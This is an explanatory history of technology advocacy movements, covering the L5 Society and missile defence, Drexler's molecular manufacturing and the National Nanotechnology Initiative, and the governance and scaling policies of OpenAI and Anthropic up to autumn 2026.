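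High Frontier has a better claim to have inspired the Initiative, because its panel included friends of Reagan and presented its findings to him in January 1982. Koglin considers it a significant inspiration but notes that historians disagree. On the panel, Graham wanted to use existing technology quickly, while the physicist Edward Teller favoured beam weapons that did not yet exist. Koglin argues that their quarrel and the long list of extra projects put off Reagan, who wanted something simple. Michaud also concludes that Reagan was persuaded by arguments about defence, not by the ideas about space industry that High Frontier had borrowed. The Initiative would probably have gone ahead without the L5 Society, which mattered more as a source of staff, publicity and enthusiasm.

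### The split and the merger

Some members had objected from the start. In 1979 Jim Heaphy, an L5 member and former anti-war activist, helped to found a group, later named the Progressive Space Forum, that favoured space development and opposed weapons in orbit. It had just over 200 members in 1984. In January 1983 the Federation of American Scientists, which the young atomic scientists had founded in 1945, hired John Pike, one of the Forum's organisers, to lobby on space weapons. He had more influence there, and by June he was leading weekly meetings of lobbyists and congressional aides. Congress cut Reagan's budget request for the Initiative, but by less than its opponents wanted.

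The leaders of the Planetary Society, a group devoted to exploring other planets, also opposed the Initiative. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, went to Congress with Richard Garwin, who had argued against missile defence in 1968, to deliver a petition for talks on space weapons.

The L5 Society published articles for and against missile defence in space. At its convention in April 1984, Keith Henson, Pournelle and others asked the society to endorse it, and some members feared an open split. The board avoided one by taking no position, which left members free to work for Graham or against him.

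In 1987 L5 merged with the National Space Institute to form the National Space Society. The institute was a more conventional group that grew out of the work of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Pournelle had reportedly once compared L5 to the communists and the institute to the social democrats. By 1987 L5 had been moving towards the institute's kind of programme for several years, so the merger is weak evidence that the quarrel over lasers broke the society. Brandt-Erichsen, an officer of both L5 and the merged society, does not mention missile defence in his history.

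### Why members chose the military route

Missile defence and space settlement needed much of the same infrastructure. Michaud lists heavy launchers, compact power supplies and ways of assembling large structures in orbit. A movement that cannot pay for this infrastructure may adopt the goals of a sponsor that can, hoping to use it for its own ends later. The sociologist William Bainbridge named this strategy the "military detour". Von Braun had followed it when he built rockets for Hitler's army.

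Keith Henson opened the discussion of lasers in orbit before Hunter or Rather had circulated their papers, and in 1979 he proposed the bargain to the society's members himself. Hunter and Rather were not really outsiders, since Hunter had written in 1966 that expanding through the solar system might bring a new Renaissance, and Rather was looking for a way to send people into space in large numbers. The case therefore differs from the usual picture of co-optation, in which a powerful outsider draws a movement in. The nearest parallel among the earlier cases is the Tennessee Valley Authority's agreement with the farm lobby, in which a reforming body accepted an ally's priorities in return for support.

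Some space advocates wanted missile defence for its own sake, so they had not given up their goals by supporting it. The novelist Frederik Pohl complained that most of the writers who supported Star Wars wanted to "trick the military into spending money on space", and that fits Henson's articles fairly well. But Pournelle, a committed anti-communist, had discussed laser defences in a book he co-wrote years before the L5 Society existed, and Carolyn Henson seems to have changed her mind about deterrence.

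The others could benefit from the bargain only if the sponsor built what the settlers needed, which for a while looked possible. In August 1983 the California Space Institute held a conference on military uses of material from the Moon and asteroids, at the request of a former NASA administrator who was studying missile defence for Reagan. Hunter and Vajk took part. But research on sensors and lasers did not require a lunar mine or 60 launches a year. The Initiative's office spent $26 billion over ten years and put just over a dozen spacecraft into orbit. According to The Space Review, the programme gave some momentum to work on reusable rockets. It also paid for Clementine, a probe that tested missile sensors while looking for resources on the Moon. A former contributor to the L5 Society's magazine managed that mission.

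The settlers therefore got a little of what they wanted, but not the cheap launches that the rest depended on. Their choice also lost them allies on the left, including the editor Norman Cousins, who had supported space exploration but said that military uses would force people like him to oppose the space programme. A different choice probably would not have got them a settlement, because the power satellites had lost their funding three years before Reagan's speech and nobody had found another way to pay for it.

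## Nanotechnology and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, 1986 to 2006

K. Eric Drexler, who had been active in the L5 Society as a student, wanted to build molecule-sized machines that could make almost anything from atoms, and he popularised the word "nanotechnology" for this plan. Advocates of space settlement had adopted a rich sponsor's goals in the hope of getting their rockets. Drexler's field also attracted a rich sponsor, the American government, which spent billions of dollars on very different research that it also called nanotechnology.

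### Drexler's molecular machines

Living cells contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, makes a protein by joining small molecules in the order specified by genetic instructions. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that scientists who learned to design proteins could build molecular machines of their own. Those machines would build better ones, which could make devices and materials to exact atomic specifications.

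His book for general readers, *Engines of Creation* (1986), called the better machines "assemblers". An assembler would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond, one after another. It could also copy itself, which mattered because a single protein-sized machine would take an extremely long time to make anything visible. If every assembler made one copy an hour, one machine would become more than 16 million within a day.

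The machines' ability to copy themselves also made them dangerous, because people might not be able to stop the copying. Drexler warned that both self-copying assemblers and artificial intelligence could endanger humanity and all other life. He thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted society to study the consequences before it arrived. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, for this purpose. In 1992 he published his book *Nanosystems*, which was based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and set out the physics and engineering in detail.

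### How the word widened

Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, had used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler, in 1974, to describe very precise machining. Other scientists were learning to work at this scale without assemblers. Two IBM researchers shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show individual atoms on a surface. A few years later, Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Chemists and materials scientists were making tiny particles, thin films and carbon tubes.

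In 1999 a group of government scientists wrote a definition that covered most of this work. They defined nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications" (Roco, 2023, *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*). A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a molecule. There was a good scientific reason for choosing this range, because small particles have a large surface area for their volume and quantum effects become important, so a familiar material can behave in new ways. But the definition was based on size, whereas Drexler's had been based on a way of building things.

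Ari Requicha, who ran a molecular robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, later criticised the official definition for including thin films, which he did not consider nanotechnology, and for leaving out positioning single atoms, as Eigler had done with xenon.

The broad definition suited nearly everyone who might receive money. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray 2005), a history of the American programme, explains that budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated in the 1990s, and nanotechnology gave these fields a way to catch up. Twelve federal agencies already had work under way. Grants could go to individual researchers across the country, unlike the money for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress had cancelled. Senator Trent Lott hoped some of the new research centres would be in places like his home state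 of Mississippi. Companies could also relabel products already in development as nanotechnology.

In 2003, Gordon Wozniak, a scientist on the city council in Berkeley, California, called nanoscience existing science that people had "hyped" to get federal money, and said "You can't swing a dead cat these days" without hitting something called nano. The journalist Howard Lovy quoted him in *Spending power* (2003), a set of posts on Lovy's blog NanoBot, but disagreed, pointing out that scientists at the nearby national laboratory were planning serious new work.

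Drexler was fairly relaxed about the new meaning. He told Lovy that Intel's latest chips counted as nanotechnology under the official definition, and hoped this would make the word less frightening. But he needed another name for his own goal, and chose "molecular manufacturing". People in AI have since had a similar argument over what counts as "safety".

### From a Senate hearing to a billion dollars a year

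In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler said that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner and more efficient than any existing manufacturing method. Gore was enthusiastic, and McCray describes the hearing as the most visible discussion of nanotechnology in Congress until then.

Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, turned this interest into a programme. In 1991 he started an NSF programme on making tiny particles, with a budget of about $3 million. In 1997 he helped to organise a workshop comparing American research with work in Japan and Europe. The comparison showed that the United States was spending $115 million a year without much coordination. Roco then chaired a group from several agencies that planned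 a national initiative. In March 1999 he asked the White House for about $500 million a year, and his proposal beat several others.

The timing helped, because scientists could no longer rely on the Cold War to justify their budgets and politicians were worried about foreign competitors. Roco's early reports were sober, but the campaign soon borrowed from the visions he had wanted to leave behind. In April 1998 Neal Lane, who later became President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler's writings. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, testified in June 1999. He had cancer, and spoke of the medical advances that nanoscale research might bring. He also promised that the work would be "small science", done by individual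 researchers.

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where the physicist Richard Feynman had given a lecture in 1959 about building and writing on a very small scale. Clinton spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. That autumn Congress approved about $465 million, 72 per cent more than the government had spent on such research the year before. By 2004 spending had reached nearly $1 billion a year. Roco estimates that the total had reached about $40 billion by 2023.

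Meanwhile, the dangers Drexler had described were becoming better known. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines might destroy whole ecosystems, a scenario known as "grey goo", and called on researchers to stop work on them. McCray found no direct evidence that his warning affected the debate in Congress, but the programme's supporters now had a reason to avoid being associated with assemblers.

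### The study that Congress removed

In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 405 to 19 for a bill to put the Initiative into law, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The House version included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, how long it might take and what research it would need. Peterson had spoken about the technology's possible benefits at a House hearing that April.

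The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. But it replaced that study with one on the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to position them. Chemists had been doing this for years. *TNT Weekly*, a trade newsletter quoted by the Foresight Institute, compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick.

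Some of Drexler's concerns remained in the law, which also ordered a study of whether the country needed guidelines for the responsible development of nanotechnology, including "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into the environment. Congress wanted advice on how to handle such machines, even though it had dropped the question of whether anyone could build a factory out of them.

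The best evidence about who was responsible comes from an interview that Lovy published in January 2004 with Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies working on nanotechnology. Tinker said in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004) that the group's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff the previous autumn that the feasibility study was a problem, and that the government should concentrate on areas likely to have a market within about 15 years. He said people had been talking of $5 million for the study, and he thought it would only collect what Drexler and his colleagues had already written.

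In November, the Alliance's newsletter had already noted with satisfaction that the bill, "contrary to earlier drafts", contained no elaborate study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing". The Alliance's executive director, Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study (quoted in Rawstern, 2003, *Molecular Nanotechnology*). His explanation was that neither serious scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions" (quoted in Foresight Institute, *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*).

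Both statements can be true. Tinker's account is good evidence that the Alliance asked for the change, because he was describing his own organisation's lobbying. It is weaker evidence that the request was decisive, since lobbyists may exaggerate their influence and McCain's staff gave no public account. Lovy also sympathised with Drexler. The dates fit Tinker's story but do not prove it. According to NanoBot's *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003), a government spokesperson said that the Senate draft of 30 October already included studies of self-assembly and of self-replicating machines, much like the final law.

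Cost was probably not the main objection, because the study's $5 million was less than 0.2 per cent of the money the law authorised. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who wanted the study, thought companies feared that talk of advanced nanotechnology would seem "spooky" and turn the public against their products. He thought this was not necessarily sinister, because the companies might have wanted people to get used to products such as stain-resistant trousers before anyone discussed weapons.

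### The Drexler-Smalley debate

President Bush signed the law on 3 December 2003. Two days earlier, *Chemical & Engineering News* had published four letters between Drexler and Smalley, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley had more in common with Drexler than the letters suggest, since he said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

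Smalley had published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so he thought an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they were moving.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to position the molecule, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

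Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but said they need water. They cannot make anything unstable in water, and no living thing makes crystals of silicon, steel or copper, which modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant to do similar chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know how, because this was a large area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

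Drexler then described a factory with no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Tiny conveyor belts would carry molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together. A molecule held in place could meet only its intended partner, so it would avoid most unwanted reactions. The arms could also bring the two molecules together repeatedly at the best angle until they reacted. He calculated that each device could do this about a million times a second with very few errors. Small machines would be productive because a part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

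In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange and a mechanical arm can control only a few of their movements. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list". He thought anything better would need a tool much like an enzyme, which would have to work in a liquid. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children", after reading school essays in which many pupils worried about self-replicating robots.

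During the exchange, Smalley had shifted from an argument about fingers to one about water, which was probably the weaker part of his final position. In June 2004 Drexler wrote to the magazine that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse the water argument, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But Smalley's objection about the short list did not depend on water, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations.

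### The 2006 review

Both men could have learned more from an independent review, which Drexler had asked for in his letters. The 2003 law required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to evaluate the Initiative, and its committee held a public workshop in February 2005. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) reports that two government officials advised the committee to keep to a few subjects and leave out the more distant possibilities, but the committee members refused. One of them, Alan Goldstein, said that if they did not look into molecular manufacturing, "we can all go home!" The member who argued most strongly for studying it, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, also advised the Foresight Institute.

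The review came out in 2006. According to Drexler's own summary, the committee found that the analysis behind molecular manufacturing used accepted science and dealt with the main technical questions. It also found that only experiments, not calculations, could show whether the idea would work, and that such research deserved support. Adam Keiper, who had reported on the workshop and was sympathetic to Drexler, quoted this summary in The New Atlantis and thought it fair. On this reading, the committee did not accept Smalley's claim that the idea was impossible, but it did not think Drexler had proved his case either.

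The committee therefore examined roughly the question that the Alliance had wanted removed, so the change to the law mattered less than it seemed to in 2003. Later funding decisions mattered more. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's lecture, Keiper wrote that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the early experiments that the committee had recommended.

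### Three explanations

Drexler's supporters often say chemists and materials scientists hijacked his field. They argue that politicians voted for nanotechnology funding because his vision excited them, and that the researchers who received the money then ridiculed him. Some of the evidence supports this. During the House debate in November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", which The New Atlantis cites as a sign of what Congress believed it was funding. McCray, who has no obvious stake in the dispute, also thinks that Drexler helped bring nanotechnology to politicians' attention and that officials repackaged his ideas.

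But McCray lists other reasons for the vote that would have applied even without Drexler, such as competition with Japan and the wish to help neglected sciences. The government had also never funded assemblers, so the chemists did not take over an existing budget.

Richard Jones, a British physicist who has written a book on nanotechnology, rejects the hijacking story more completely. In Soft Machines' *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, he calls it "misleading at almost every point". Feynman's lecture was a loose collection of ideas rather than a plan, and people treated it as the start of the field only much later. Some of those ideas came true, including very small writing, which underlies modern computing. Jones thinks the story gives Drexler too little credit, because Drexler's early work relied on biology, which Feynman had barely discussed. The story also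 centres on the United States, where Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place. He said the quarrel did not matter elsewhere.

These points weaken the claim that Drexler owned the field, but they do not account for the lobbying over the study. The comparison with other countries may also not be fully independent, because some of them may have adopted the American programme's broad definition. Roco says that about 80 countries had nanotechnology activities by 2005, partly inspired by that programme.

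Jones also thinks that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology when he moved from ribosomes to miniature gears and factories. Biology shows that molecular machines are possible, but they work in water, where physics at this scale is quite unlike the physics of ordinary machinery. Researchers have made molecules react using a scanning tunnelling microscope, but Jones says this proved harder and less useful than people had expected.

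Supporters compared molecular manufacturing with quantum computing, another ambitious idea without a practical product. An anonymous reader of Keiper's workshop report replied that scientists had already run simple quantum calculations, whereas nobody had used molecular tools to perform even one basic step of the kind *Nanosystems* described. This is a good reason for an agency to have preferred quantum computing, but it does not justify refusing a cheap study or ignoring a recommendation to fund some first experiments.

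A third explanation is that Drexler's side made enemies of the people it most needed. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests this in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which chose cases partly for their resemblance to the young field of research on AI risks. (The report mistakenly dates the Initiative to 2003, the year of the law.) He argues that advocates sought public attention before doing much technical work and annoyed chemists by speaking dismissively of chemistry. Some chemists also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought Drexler's field a lot of money. Chemists responded with boundary work, meaning efforts to mark some people or ideas as outside legitimate science. Muehlhauser sees the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, but stresses that he is unsure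 how much it affected either field.

The boundary work started well before the Initiative. In 1991 a critic quoted in *Science* called Drexler's movement "nanoreligion". A few years later the chemist David Jones placed nanotechnology in a "freak-show" of over-optimistic forecasts. But Drexler had published a technical paper five years before *Engines of Creation*, and *Nanosystems* appeared long before Roco proposed the Initiative. By then his reputation may have been hard to change. His warnings probably hurt his standing as much as his manners did, because they gave people who wanted funding a reason to call his machines impossible. Smalley openly worried that talk of danger would weaken public support for the field.

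The three explanations fit together fairly well. Doubts about feasibility explain why most agencies preferred ordinary chemistry and materials science. The earlier hostility and the fear of alarming the public help explain why they would not fund even a test of the idea. Companies and government scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and some of the promises but did not bring in the people behind them, so the case reached only about the second of Coy and Hedeen's four stages. Once officials had defined nanotechnology by size, they could fund the field generously without funding what Drexler had meant by the word.

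Drexler's call for foresight had more success than the machines he proposed. The 2003 law required research on the ethical and environmental effects of nanotechnology, public discussions, and a centre to study its consequences for society. It also required the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

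## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies founded on AI safety

Drexler warned about a dangerous technology but never controlled the laboratories or the money. Several people with similar worries about AI founded companies to build AI themselves. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in London in 2010, met one of their first investors through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Fear that Google would dominate AI helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders led to Anthropic's. Both are now frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models.

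### OpenAI's promises, 2015 to 2019

Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Elon Musk and a group of researchers. Earlier that year Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was a non-profit, and its founders said it would work to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work on AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

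OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the charter's most unusual promise. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise turned Bostrom's warning against a race into a company rule. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified, and there is no public sign that it has applied the clause.

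The non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. Its researchers were finding that AI models improved when they were larger and trained on more data, but training them took far more computing power than donors would pay for. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later.

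### The board crisis and the Superalignment team

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's control to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They said he had been "not consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board also approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger, but he declined. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

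The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and the main investor could have taken the work elsewhere. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development, so this may not be a case of financial interests overriding safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Toner later said that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which suggests that the directors had trouble overseeing the company, whatever they thought about its safety.

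In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do. The following autumn, Interconnects' essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued that OpenAI could no longer keep its promise of computing power as competition and the cost of new models grew. Computing power is a useful measure here because safety and product teams cannot use the same chips at the same time.

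### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge this because state law protects charitable assets. After talking to both offices, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, and it completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests.

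The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Shares sold since then would have reduced these percentages. The Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But investors' returns are no longer capped, so if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders once imagined, the Foundation will receive roughly a quarter of the gains instead of everything above the cap.

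The attorneys general set conditions in return for not opposing the plan.

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it.
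- The Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair, within a year.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

At first, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation overruled the company, the directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The deal looks like a compromise in the sense set out earlier, since it is fairly clear what each side gave up. Investors got rid of the cap, and state officials got a written safety power that they can enforce, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the charter.

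### Anthropic and its Trust

Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela had led safety and policy. They left with several colleagues who also doubted how seriously OpenAI's leaders took safety, and seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. Its first large investment, $124 million, also came from the AI safety movement, through a group led by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute.

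Anthropic had a working version of its AI model, Claude, in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT. It said at the time that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By autumn 2024, Interconnects noted, many people thought Anthropic had the strongest publicly available model.

Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation and added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for them to elect one of the five directors at first and eventually three. The Trust can now elect a majority of the board.

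In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The Trust's membership supports this description. One of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading AI safety researcher, but the four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national-security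 specialist, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a physicist, with one seat empty.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing directors** | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects a majority and the founders' share decides the rest |
| **Stopping a release** | The Foundation's safety committee can order it | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy decide, under a board that the Trust can replace |
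| **Large investors** | Microsoft cannot appoint directors | Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes, and public shareholders have at most 49.9 per cent |
| **Checking the overseers** | Attorneys general can enforce their conditions | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |

OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety decisions than Anthropic's do, although Anthropic has a reputation for being the more cautious company. OpenAI's directors have to set shareholders' interests aside in these decisions, whereas Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance those interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

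### When must Anthropic pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first scaling policy, a developer's set of rules on which safeguards it must have before training or releasing more capable models. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. These were modelled on laboratory biosafety levels and are similar to the four levels in the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could meet the requirements for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

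Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. It gives its reasons in the 2026 policy's changelog and in its notes on each version.

| Version | When Anthropic must pause or delay | Main reason it gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | Whenever it cannot meet the safety requirements for a model's level | – |
| **2.0**, October 2024 | Same basic rule, but staff argue that a model is far enough from a danger threshold instead of relying on tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests go out of date, and testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests |
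| **2.1**, March 2025 | Same rule, but it need not define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| **2.2**, May 2025 | Same rule, but security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | The main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards |
| **3.0**, February 2026 | Only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | A company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
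| **3.1**, April 2026 | Same two situations, with a statement that it may also choose to pause at other times | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| **3.2**, April 2026 | Same two situations | It gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of risk and approve the reviewers |
| **3.3**, May 2026 | Same two situations | It redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to fit the threat better |
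| **3.4**, July 2026 | Same two situations, but with a narrower definition of the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

Anthropic and OpenAI had both added exceptions to their safety policies before Anthropic rewrote its own. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. From 2024 it said it might also do so if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI, which had published a scaling policy in December 2023, added a similar exception in April 2025 in case a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

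Under the current version, Anthropic may have to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safety or delay until it can.

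If Anthropic and two rivals were a few months apart and one of the rivals had weak safeguards, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. This is roughly the kind of race that early advocates of AI safety feared most. A binding promise to stop would have been most valuable in such a race, and would also have required the company to give up the most.

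"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. It means AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automated research has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Under version 3.4, AI does not meet the doubling test if it speeds up research enormously but other sources of progress slow down and the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic argues that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating.

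Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet reliably protect a model from top-priority hacking operations by the most capable governments.

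These are reasonable objections to the old policy, and the RAND finding came from outside the company. But they might equally have been reasons to stop at that point, as the old promise implied. Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. It made the change before reaching the levels it thought it might be unable to meet. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that the model had not.

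Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". But the old commitment was less binding than it sounded, because Anthropic's board could always change the policy. The new version usefully requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and requires both the board and the Trust to approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous.

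Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it does not treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. That is probably real progress. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, so these goals cannot replace a rule that might force it to stop.

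### The dissent of autumn 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 because he could not reconcile the work with his values (Müller, 2026, *The world is in peril*). Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew much more attention. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on the team that does the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. He also urged other employees to reconsider their work.

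Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though his forecast could still be wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), responded with his own estimate. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems. Coxon and Hubinger therefore seem to agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

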